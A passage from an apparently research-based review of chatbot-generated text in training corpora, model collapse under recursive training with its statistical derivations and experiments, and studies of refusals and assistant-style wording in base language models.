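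Counting stock phrases avoids the need for a detector, but the result depends on which chatbot wrote the text. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025), Dingfelder and Riess searched a benchmark of 56,000 texts from four models for standard refusals and for opening phrases such as "Here is". Such an opening appeared in 94.7% of the texts from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, but in only eight texts from ChatGPT. All the patterns together matched about 2% of ChatGPT's output. A count of such phrases on the web would miss nearly everything from a model like ChatGPT, as well as any text from which a person had deleted the opening line.

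Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", are a less distinct sign of generated text. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 of them on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and two years later it was still 26. Over the same two years the frequency of em dashes rose from 5 to 11 per 10,000 words, after hardly changing before. Generated text would therefore seem to have stopped spreading in early 2024 if judged by the words, but to have only just started if judged by the dashes. Chatbots' habits change from one version to the next, and the list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

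### From web pages to training tokens

Developers usually combine crawls from many years, and the older ones contain hardly any generated text, so even an exact figure for the current web would not give the share in a corpus. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, about 6% of the pages in a corpus drawn evenly from the snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 would be generated, a quarter of the share in the latest snapshot.

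Filtering then changes the share, but the direction is hard to predict. A developer who favours well-connected sites, or .edu and .gov domains, will keep fewer generated pages. A quality filter that selects for clear, well-organised explanation may keep more of them, since chatbots write that way. None of the four surveys measured the share after a developer's filters.

Developers could use a detector as a filter, but at the error rates above, removing every flagged page from a corpus with 6% generated pages would still leave about 1.8%. About half of the removed pages would be written by humans, and these would not be a random sample of human writing.

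Pages also differ in length, and developers choose how often to repeat each part of a corpus. A small collection of synthetic textbooks used four times in training has four times the weight it would have if used once.

In the training data of recent open models, text that developers generated on purpose may well outweigh generated text that got in by accident. If Trinity's mix included all 8 trillion synthetic tokens, and 6% of the remaining 12 trillion were also generated, the accidental part would be about 0.7 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the deliberate part. For Qwen3, the two parts would be about equal on the lowest reading of "trillions".

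A cut-off date for web pages therefore gives less protection than it seems to. A developer could use only pages from before ChatGPT's release, have a 2025 model rewrite them as questions and answers, and still produce a corpus full of an assistant's prose.

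## How recursive training removes rare events

Alibaba used Qwen2 models to write part of the corpus for Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 models to write part of the corpus for Qwen3. Each model in such a chain learns partly from its predecessor's output, so the distribution of generated text can change from one generation to the next. Its tails, the rare outcomes, tend to disappear first. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) called the overall deterioration "model collapse", a term that other researchers define differently.

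### The loop and its errors

In the simplest version of the chain, a researcher fits a model to a human dataset, samples a new dataset of the same size from the model, trains the next model only on those samples, and repeats the process. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Keeping human text in the training data can change the outcome, but the worst case is still useful because it shows the mechanism on its own.

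Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early from late model collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution has little in common with the original and often has much less variety.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) traces collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is finite sampling. A limited sample can miss things that the model would sometimes produce, so the next model is not trained on them. This error disappears as the sample grows.

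Limited expressiveness means that the model cannot represent the distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can represent a single bell curve exactly. Imperfect optimisation refers to biases in the training procedure and its objective, which would remain even with unlimited data and a fully expressive model.

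### Losing an answer for good

Finite sampling is easiest to follow in a model that only counts. Suppose that, for one question, the model gives each answer the share it had in a training sample of $n$ answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.001 in human text and $n$ is 1,000, the sample misses it with probability

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the answer never turns up in the sample, the model gives it a probability of zero and never generates it, so no later model can learn it. If it turns up exactly once, its probability in the next round is 0.001 again, with the same risk of being lost. By the tenth generation, about 84% of such chains have lost the answer.

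Sampling leaves each answer's probability unchanged when averaged across chains. In the 16% of chains where the rare answer survives, its average probability has risen to about 0.006, which offsets its loss in the others. But once an answer's probability reaches zero in a chain, it stays there. Seddik and colleagues prove that a chain eventually settles on a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. If 60% of people say "yes" and 40% say "no", then 60% of chains end up always answering "yes" and the rest always answer "no".

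*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before recursively trained models forget a word is roughly proportional to the word's count in the original corpus. By the paper's formula, a word that occurred 10 times has a 50% chance of being lost within about 27 generations. For a word that occurred 100 times, it takes about 290 generations to reach the same chance. The paper's bounds held closely in experiments that trained simple word-sequence models on Wikipedia text and sampled a million tokens per generation.

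Common words therefore survive for a very long time. But a language model predicts from a context, and Seddik and colleagues point out that the relevant $n$ is the number of examples of that context, which may be small even in a huge corpus. So an unusual answer to a specific question can disappear while the model's overall vocabulary hardly changes.

Unlike a table of counts, a neural network gives every token some probability and can generalize from similar contexts, so an answer missing from its training data may reappear in its output. It can also give probability to text that no person would write.

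### The shrinking spread

The loss of variety follows a simple formula. Take two independent draws from the counting model. Each draw picks one of the $n$ training examples, so with probability $1/n$ both pick the same example and must agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the previous model. If $D_m$ is the expected probability that two draws from generation $m$ differ, then

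$$D_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m D_0.$$

The same argument works for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is half the average squared difference between two draws from the sample. With probability $1/n$ the two draws are the same point and the difference is zero, so

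$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{m+1}^2 \mid \sigma_m^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_m^2.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the average variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. A typical chain keeps only about 13%, but a few chains keep much more and raise the average.

Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to correct the bias in the variance estimate, which keeps the average variance across chains constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a chain still goes to zero with probability 1. The errors multiply from one generation to the next. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so the variance in a typical chain shrinks even when the average across chains does not.

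The mean also drifts randomly, because each generation estimates it from a finite sample. In the maximum-likelihood case, the average variance within chains and the variance between their means add up to exactly the original variance. After 100 generations of 100 samples, 37% of the original variance remains within each chain on average, and the other 63% is between the chains' means.

### Decoding settings

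How text is sampled can also remove the tails. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature and small top-p among the causes. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$, and drops the rest.

At a temperature of 0.7, an answer with a probability of 1% falls to 0.14% in one generation and to less than 0.01% in two, even with unlimited samples and perfect training. A 60% majority grows to 64% after one generation and 92% after five. Unlike with finite sampling, the majority answer eventually displaces the others in every chain. Experiments on language models usually combine the effects of low temperature and finite sampling.

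### Experiments on language models

The best-known experiment, published in *Nature*, used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters that was small even then. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the output. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

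Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. When later models trained without the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, or 0.7 to 0.9 bits per token. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, with ten training passes instead of five, the degradation was minor.

The researchers also measured how probable each generated passage was under the first model. Over the generations, more passages had very low perplexity, as one would expect if the unlikely ones were disappearing. But recursive training also added errors while it removed rare human text, so the distribution grew longer at the high-perplexity end, with passages that the first model would almost never have written. For example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different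 colours.

Researchers penalised repeated phrases during generation to test whether repetition caused the collapse. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite sampling, because the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation by keeping the five best candidates at each step. Beam search would discard most unlikely text even if the model were perfect.

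Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured which kinds of variety disappear. They trained six generations of OPT-350M on news summaries, scientific abstracts and short stories. Only the first generation trained on human text, and each generation started from the same base model. They measured lexical diversity as the share of three-word sequences that are unique, syntactic diversity as the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning.

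| Task | Diversity (%) | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Lexical | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Lexical | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Lexical | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
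| | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, meaning varied almost as much at the end as at the start, but wording became less varied in all three tasks and sentence structure in two. They conclude that creative tasks suffer most, which is true for syntax. But most of the lexical loss in stories came in the first generation, before any model had trained on generated text, so recursion can't explain it. Between the first and sixth generations, lexical diversity fell by about 19 points in summaries and abstracts and by less than 6 in stories. The decoding settings also differed between tasks. Guo and colleagues generated summaries with a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.1, which removes most of the tail of the token distribution at every step.

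Lexical and syntactic diversity in stories fell faster when the researchers discarded the 20% that a classifier rated least grammatical, probably because such filters are more likely to keep common phrasing. Developers who filter synthetic data for quality, as Qwen's did, may therefore be reducing its diversity further.

Some of the fast collapses in published experiments may be artefacts of how the software seeded its random sampling. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages. When the software reused one random seed, and so the same random draws, for every prompt in every generation, the share of unique four-word sequences fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations in seven of the models. With a separate seed for each prompt, the share stayed at 0.98 or above. Liu and Han found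 the same seeding pattern in one published study of model collapse but did not check others.

With independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of the samples from one, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols, but its diversity score stayed near 1 because each sample was a different piece of nonsense. In *SIGMA* (2026), each generation restarted from the same base model and trained on a fixed budget of synthetic and real text. The generated text also changed slowly, narrowing mildly but steadily over fifty generations.

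### Which scores react first

Some fidelity scores show the loss of rare outcomes much sooner than others. Suppose 90% of people give the same answer to a question, and the other 10% give a hundred different answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. The table shows the counting model's average results with 1,000 samples per generation.

| Measure | Human answers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
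| Rare answers still present | 100 | 63 | 16 |
| Entropy of the answers | 1.13 bits | 1.05 bits | about 0.8 bits |
| Total variation distance from people | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 19.0% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Share of the common answer | 90% | 90% | 90% |

By the tenth generation, 84 of the hundred rare answers have disappeared, and entropy has fallen by about a quarter. The total variation distance is still small enough to be mistaken for sampling error in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. A tester who draws thirty answers will see about three rare ones in any generation, because the few remaining rare answers have become more likely as the others disappeared. To notice the loss, the tester has to draw far more samples or read the probability of each rare answer directly.

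Average loss on human text also rises little when a model makes rare answers less likely. If the model cuts the probability of a 0.1% answer to a tenth, its loss on that question rises by only 0.002 bits. Cutting the probability to one in a million raises the loss by 0.009 bits. Loss rises noticeably only when much of the tail disappears at once or the model makes other errors as well. A neural network's probabilities do not normally reach zero, so it avoids the infinite loss that a model estimating probabilities from counts would have when a missing answer appeared in the test text.

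Loss can even improve if the test text comes from the same chain of models. Guo and colleagues used perplexity to check how well their models fit the training data. On their story task, it fell from 14.1 in the first generation to 2.7 in the sixth, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Comparing a model's loss on its own output with its loss on human text is more informative, because narrowing lowers the loss on the model's own output and tends to raise the loss on human text.

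Measuring only the total share of a broad category can miss losses within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, with noise added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had moved other items into the bag category while making typical bags less typical. Similarly, in a survey test that sorts free-text answers into a few groups, the share of "other" might hold steady while the opinions in it change.

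*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that marginalised communities and speakers of less-documented languages are often in the tails of the distribution, so recursive training may affect them earlier and more severely. A score averaged over the whole population gives these groups little weight. *SynthSentry* (2026), which aims to detect generated text in corpora, uses a tail-sensitive measure because earlier theory suggests that recursive training cuts off the tail instead of thinning it evenly.

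### Narrowing and character

A model that has lost its rare answers keeps giving the same few answers, which can look like a settled character. In Liu and Han's experiment, a single phrase appeared in every sample from StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations with the reused seed, although the prompts were unrelated. When they gave each prompt its own seed, the phrase still appeared in 46% of the samples. The phrase was in none of the prompts; the random draws had put it into two texts in the first round of generation, and training had spread it from there. Someone who saw only the final model would find a stable verbal habit in contexts that did not call for it, and would have no clue that it came from the random numbers in the sampling software.

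Prompts such as diaries and old letters can't distinguish a narrowed model from a persona-like one, because a narrowed model may have lost the rarer voices and would then fail on these prompts too.

Repeating the whole chain with new random draws is a more informative test of whether finite sampling caused the narrowing. If it did, different chains should settle on different answers, in proportion to the answers' original shares. If the chains keep settling on the same answer, something is pulling them toward it, possibly the learner's own bias. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a finding from cognitive science that when ideal Bayesian learners teach one another in a chain, what they pass on converges to their shared prior, the assumptions they held before seeing any data.

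Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied this idea to the open base models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran ten generations with 50,000 generated passages each, repeated every condition five times, and always restarted from the same base model. Rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones, along a curve close to the one researchers have measured in people. A score for how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score also rose and then fell when the chain started from artificially regular text, as one would expect if the learner's bias were shaping the result.

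That bias isn't necessarily a character. The default temperature was 0.8, which favours common forms in every chain. A pretrained model's prior also includes everything it learned from its corpus, so the chains might converge on an assistant's voice only because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of assistant text. To rule out the effect of decoding, researchers would have to sample at a temperature of 1 without top-p.

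Whether the answers fit together can also help distinguish drift from a persona. In the counting model, each question drifts separately. On ten questions that each have a 60% majority, a fully collapsed chain would give the majority answer on about six and the minority answer on about four, a combination that might match no one's views. A persona should give answers that one kind of speaker would plausibly hold together. This evidence is weaker for a neural network, because its contexts share parameters, so drift on one question can affect another.

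In a laboratory chain, researchers have the exact text each model learned from, so they can check whether the model's probability distribution is narrower than the distribution of that text. Any extra narrowing must come from the model or its training, and a persona is one possible cause.

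## What happens when human text stays in the mix

In most of the chains in the previous section, each model was trained only on its predecessor's output. Real corpora keep the human text that earlier models learned from and add generated text to it. Keeping the human text prevents runaway deterioration, but a model trained on the mixture can still fail to match the distribution of human text, and most of the damage can come in the first round.

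### Three regimes

Researchers distinguish three ways of assembling the next model's training data. Under replacement, the next model trains only on the latest model's output. Under accumulation, it trains on the original data plus the output of every model so far. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added a third regime, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it because computing budgets are limited.

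The counting model from the previous section shows how each regime affects rare answers. It again has a hundred rare answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. The chain starts with 1,000 human answers, and every model generates 1,000 more. The table gives the average number of rare answers that a model can still produce.

| Regime | Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
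| Replacement | The latest 1,000 generated answers | 63 | 16 | Usually none |
| Accumulation | All human and generated answers so far | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Accumulation, fixed budget | 1,000 answers drawn from the pool | 63 | about 42 | about 39 |

Under accumulation, the human sample stays in the training data, so no answer in it can disappear. The 37 answers that the sample missed stay missing, since no later text contains them. With a fixed budget, any one model may miss a rare answer that is still in the pool, but a later model can recover it.

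Kazdan and colleagues found the same ordering for average loss in five settings, including the pretraining of small language models. Loss on the original kind of data rose fastest under replacement. With a fixed budget, it rose more slowly and usually levelled off, but at a higher level than under full accumulation.

### Why accumulation bounds the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) proves a bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ input features. The original labels come from the true weights plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In each later generation, the current model labels $n$ inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

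Under replacement, each fit equals the previous fit plus a new random error. The errors add up, so the expected squared error of generation $m$ is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\, m.$$

Under accumulation, the new batch is only $1/m$ of the data. The older batches alone would reproduce the previous model's weights, and the new batch would give those weights plus a new error. Averaging them shrinks the new error to $1/m$ of its size, and its square to $1/m^2$:

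$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's error under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error.

An accumulated dataset is also larger, which could explain the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a chain that discards the old data but generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one. Its error grows only logarithmically with the number of generations, but still without limit, so keeping the old data matters apart from the dataset's size.

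The same factor appears in the counting model, where accumulation raises the variance of an answer's share to at most $\pi^2/6$ times what the human sample alone would give. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

The proof reuses the same inputs in every generation, treats the features as independent with equal variance, and requires $n$ to be at least $d+2$. Every generation adds a batch of the same size, and only the first batch is human data. For fidelity tests, the most important assumption is that each model adds noise of the correct size to its labels. This is like sampling at a temperature of 1 from a model without systematic errors, so the generated data differs from the original only by chance. The theorem covers error in the predicted averages, not whether the spread of the data survives.

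In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, language models with up to 125 million parameters deteriorated under replacement, but their loss stayed level or fell under accumulation. The training data was TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was generated, and the experiment couldn't test whether the variety of human writing survives. An experiment on photographs of faces gives better evidence about variety. Accumulation greatly slowed the deterioration, and the generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

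### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: a synthetic share as small as 1% can eventually stop additional data from improving a model. They too studied linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share $a$ of the examples follows the wrong weights, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the predictions of the wrong weights and those of the true ones. With $N$ examples in total, where $N$ is much larger than $d$, the error on real data is approximately

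$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + a^2 c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With unlimited data, the fit settles on a weighted average of the true and wrong weights. It differs from the true weights by a fraction $a$ of the difference between the two, which gives a squared error of $a^2c^2$. The same effect appears in the perfect predictor of a contaminated corpus, whose distance from human text is $a$ times the distance between generated and human text.

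The floor may be very low. At a synthetic share of 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of $c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are equal, the ordinary error reaches that level only at 10,000 examples per feature. At a share of 10%, 100 examples per feature are enough. The 1% result is correct, but the effect would be hard to notice in most tests.

The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed and define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the number of generations grow, and their generated data comes from a model with only random error, which a larger batch would reduce. Dohmatob and colleagues let the amount of data grow while the source stays wrong by the same amount. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that stops falling.

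For text written by chatbots, the fixed mismatch is the more realistic assumption. Developers use post-training to change how a model writes, and generated web pages share a positive tone. A larger corpus with the same proportion of such text would have the same bias. Giving generated text less weight would lower the floor, but Dohmatob and colleagues show that the floor disappears only as that weight approaches zero. The developer would also have to know which texts are generated.

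Their definition of synthetic data covers any data that deviates from the test distribution, so human writing from the wrong population would also create an error floor. They also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated stories, though a language model had written the original stories too, as in the TinyStories experiments. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from more data, and they expect performance to level off eventually.

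### New human text and larger experiments

People keep writing, so corpora also gain new human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case for a Gaussian distribution. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples, and the next model is fitted to everything collected so far, without labels showing which samples are real. They prove that the estimate converges to the true distribution if the real share of each batch stays at any constant level above zero, or even if it falls to zero slowly enough.

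How fast the squared error of the estimated mean falls depends on the generated share $a$ of each new batch. Below one half, the error falls in proportion to $1/N$, as it would with real data alone. Above one half, it falls as $N^{-2(1-a)}$. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99%. The surveys of newly published English pages and articles found generated shares of 35% and 50%, close to the share above which the error falls more slowly.

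For discrete distributions, such as word frequencies or survey answers, *Model non-collapse* (2025) similarly concludes that collapse is avoidable if the chance of drawing a real sample in each batch doesn't vanish. An earlier result by Seddik and colleagues sets a much stricter condition. It guarantees that later models stay close to the first one only if there is exponentially less synthetic than real data.

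Turgeman and Tirer's convergence results assume that the generated samples come from the current estimate without distortion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. New real data doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates truncation, one of four sources of error in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Truncation alone makes the model drift away from the real distribution even when every round includes fresh real data. The image generator that Zhang and colleagues retrained also received new real pictures in every round but still lost many of its most typical bags.

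The largest experiment on language models covers only one round. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of unfiltered web pages and synthetic text. An instruction-tuned Mistral model wrote the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages or composing textbook chapters. The researchers measured loss on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

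At larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%. Textbook chapters were less useful. At small scales their best share was often below 5%, and a mixture with two thirds textbook text did worse than web pages alone. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues) also reports a negative correlation between the proportion of synthetic text and performance in models pretrained on different proportions.

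Rephrased text can improve a model, which is evidence against the claim that any synthetic text makes a model worse. This doesn't refute the theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the real training data follows the same distribution as the test data. Unfiltered web pages, like rephrased text, differ from the test texts, and the cleaner prose of rephrased text can make up for some of what the rewriting changes.

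Synthetic text could lower the loss, but it also slightly narrowed the distribution of individual tokens, which matters more for fidelity. A developer who chooses a mixture by its loss may therefore accept a narrower vocabulary without noticing. One of the two rephrasing styles turned pages into conversational questions and answers, and it worked best at 30% to 50% of the mixture. Such a mixture would contain a lot of chatbot-written text in the layout that testers use for survey questions.

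Synthetic text can also help when original data is scarce. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 1,024 or fewer original examples, adding some generated ones lowered the loss on original text. With more original examples, adding generated ones almost always raised it. In that range, datasets of only original examples did better than mixtures containing ten times as many original examples. This was fine-tuning on a narrow task, so the threshold may not carry over to pretraining.

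### Which kind of collapse matters for fidelity

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, a model collapses when its average loss on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four others define collapse as a change in the shape of the distribution, which may lose its variance, lose or blend some of its main clusters, lose its tails, or gain text that the original distribution would never produce. The eighth defines it as a change in how quickly more data improves the model.

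These definitions can lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment on generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse because the error had stopped rising.

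The loss of tails matters most for fidelity tests. A survey comparison is meant to test whether a model still gives the answers that few people give, and those answers barely affect average loss. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the average loss over all real data, from tail risk, the average loss on rare data. The accumulation theorem bounds a kind of population risk, so a model can stay within the bound while doing worse on unusual opinions. The floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found also matters, because it corresponds to a lasting distance from the human distribution.

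Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average loss will not rise catastrophically or without limit in models pretrained on accumulating data. They expect models to lose some of the tails, but consider it unclear how much and how fast. They also note that researchers linking the regimes to collapse had measured almost nothing but average loss, leaving open how each regime affects the tails.

### Narrowing in a single round

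Tails can thin without recursive training if the generated text is already narrow when it enters the corpus. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), top-p sampling, temperature settings and finite samples can each cause this thinning in one round.

Take a question that 90% of people answer one way and 10% another, and suppose that a model has learned these proportions exactly. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.7, it gives the rare answer with probability

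$$\frac{0.1^{1/0.7}}{0.1^{1/0.7} + 0.9^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.042.$$

A perfect model thus gives the rare answer about 4% of the time instead of 10%. If the software then applies top-p sampling at 0.95, the rare answer disappears, because the common one already has a probability of almost 96%. The calculation treats each answer as one token. An opinion that takes a paragraph to express depends on many draws, so temperature may change its frequency by a different amount.

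Most generated text on the web comes from post-trained models, whose output is usually narrower than a base model's even before temperature is adjusted. A later section covers measurements of this narrowness. If post-training has already reduced the rare answer to 3%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces it further, to 0.7%. Temperature and post-training can push many chatbots in the same direction, so mixing their text doesn't restore the original proportions.

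Human text limits how much probability a rare answer loses over repeated rounds of training. Suppose an answer has a probability of 10% in human text, and in each round half the text in that context is human and half is sampled from the previous base model at temperature 0.7. The answer's probability falls to 7.1% in the first model trained on the mixture and 6.2% in the second, then settles at about 6%. Nearly three quarters of the total drop occurs in the first round. Without the human half, the probability would fall to 1.1% in two rounds and to almost zero soon after.

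Filtering can counter some kinds of deterioration. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, retraining on synthetic data doesn't cause collapse if an external verifier, either a person or a better model, adds information by checking the data. A verifier can remove errors from mathematics data by rejecting wrong answers, but for opinions and style there is often no correct answer to check. In those cases, a reward model of the kind Qwen's developers used may favour typical assistant responses, making the text more reliable but less varied.

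### What to expect from current base models

Today's base models, such as Qwen3, are only a few generations into such chains and also train on large amounts of other text, so total collapse is a remote possibility. In the counting model, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that trillions of models could be trained before it happens.

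A moderate shift towards common answers and an assistant's style is much more likely than model collapse, and it doesn't require a long chain of models trained on one another's output. Most of the generated text that developers add comes from assistants, so each new corpus receives the effects of post-training directly. The shift may persist as developers collect more data, unless the share of generated text falls or that text becomes more like human writing.

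The human text left in the corpus limits how much narrowing contamination can explain. If $w$ is the generated share of the text in a context, a perfect predictor gives every answer at least $1-w$ times its probability in the human part of the corpus. If 70% of the text is generated, an answer that people in the corpus give 10% of the time can't fall below 3%, even if chatbots never give it. A base model that gave this answer only 1% of the time would be narrower than its corpus.

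## Refusals, chat habits and AI self-description in base models

A perfect predictor of a corpus that mixes human and chatbot text would sound like an assistant in some contexts and like a person in others. Studies of base models have found evidence of both. Some models refuse requests in a chatbot's words, or answer a question given without context as an assistant would. One small model trained on a corpus that included chatbot transcripts hardly ever wrote as an AI except in stories about one.

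### Refusals before post-training

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although researchers used to assume that models learn to do this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the content of the request and not just to the layout of the prompt.

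The prompt's layout still mattered. Chat models use a template, a fixed arrangement of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The researchers were surprised that Qwen's base model handled its chat version's template without trouble. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they changed the reply's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 they used the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". They left out the usual introduction for its chat version, Vicuna, because that text describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, which the base model could have imitated.

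The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a model assigned a 55% probability to a refusal and 45% to a compliant reply after every request, and the two differed from the first word, greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time. If the probabilities were swapped, it would never produce one. The 48% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which a refusal was the leading continuation, and it can't be compared with how often refusals follow such requests in a corpus. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

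The refusals differed more in wording than in frequency. Many of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals closely resembled a chat model's. LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, although Meta had collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor sign of contamination, and the style of its refusals is a better one.

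Kissane and colleagues found that a direction in the activations of Qwen and Gemma chat models that controlled refusal also worked in the base models. They concluded that post-training had reinforced a mechanism the base models already had. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base to post-trained models, and found that it worked poorly, including for the same two models. Post-training seems to have changed how the models refuse as well as how often.

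### Other explanations for the refusals

Readers of the post doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense, and one suggested repeating the test on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The researchers tested a 12-billion-parameter version using the labels "User" and "Assistant", and it refused 13% of the harmful requests. Chatbot transcripts are very unlikely to have caused these refusals, since the Pile predates the spread of chatbots. One reader searched the Pile for similar refusals and found none.

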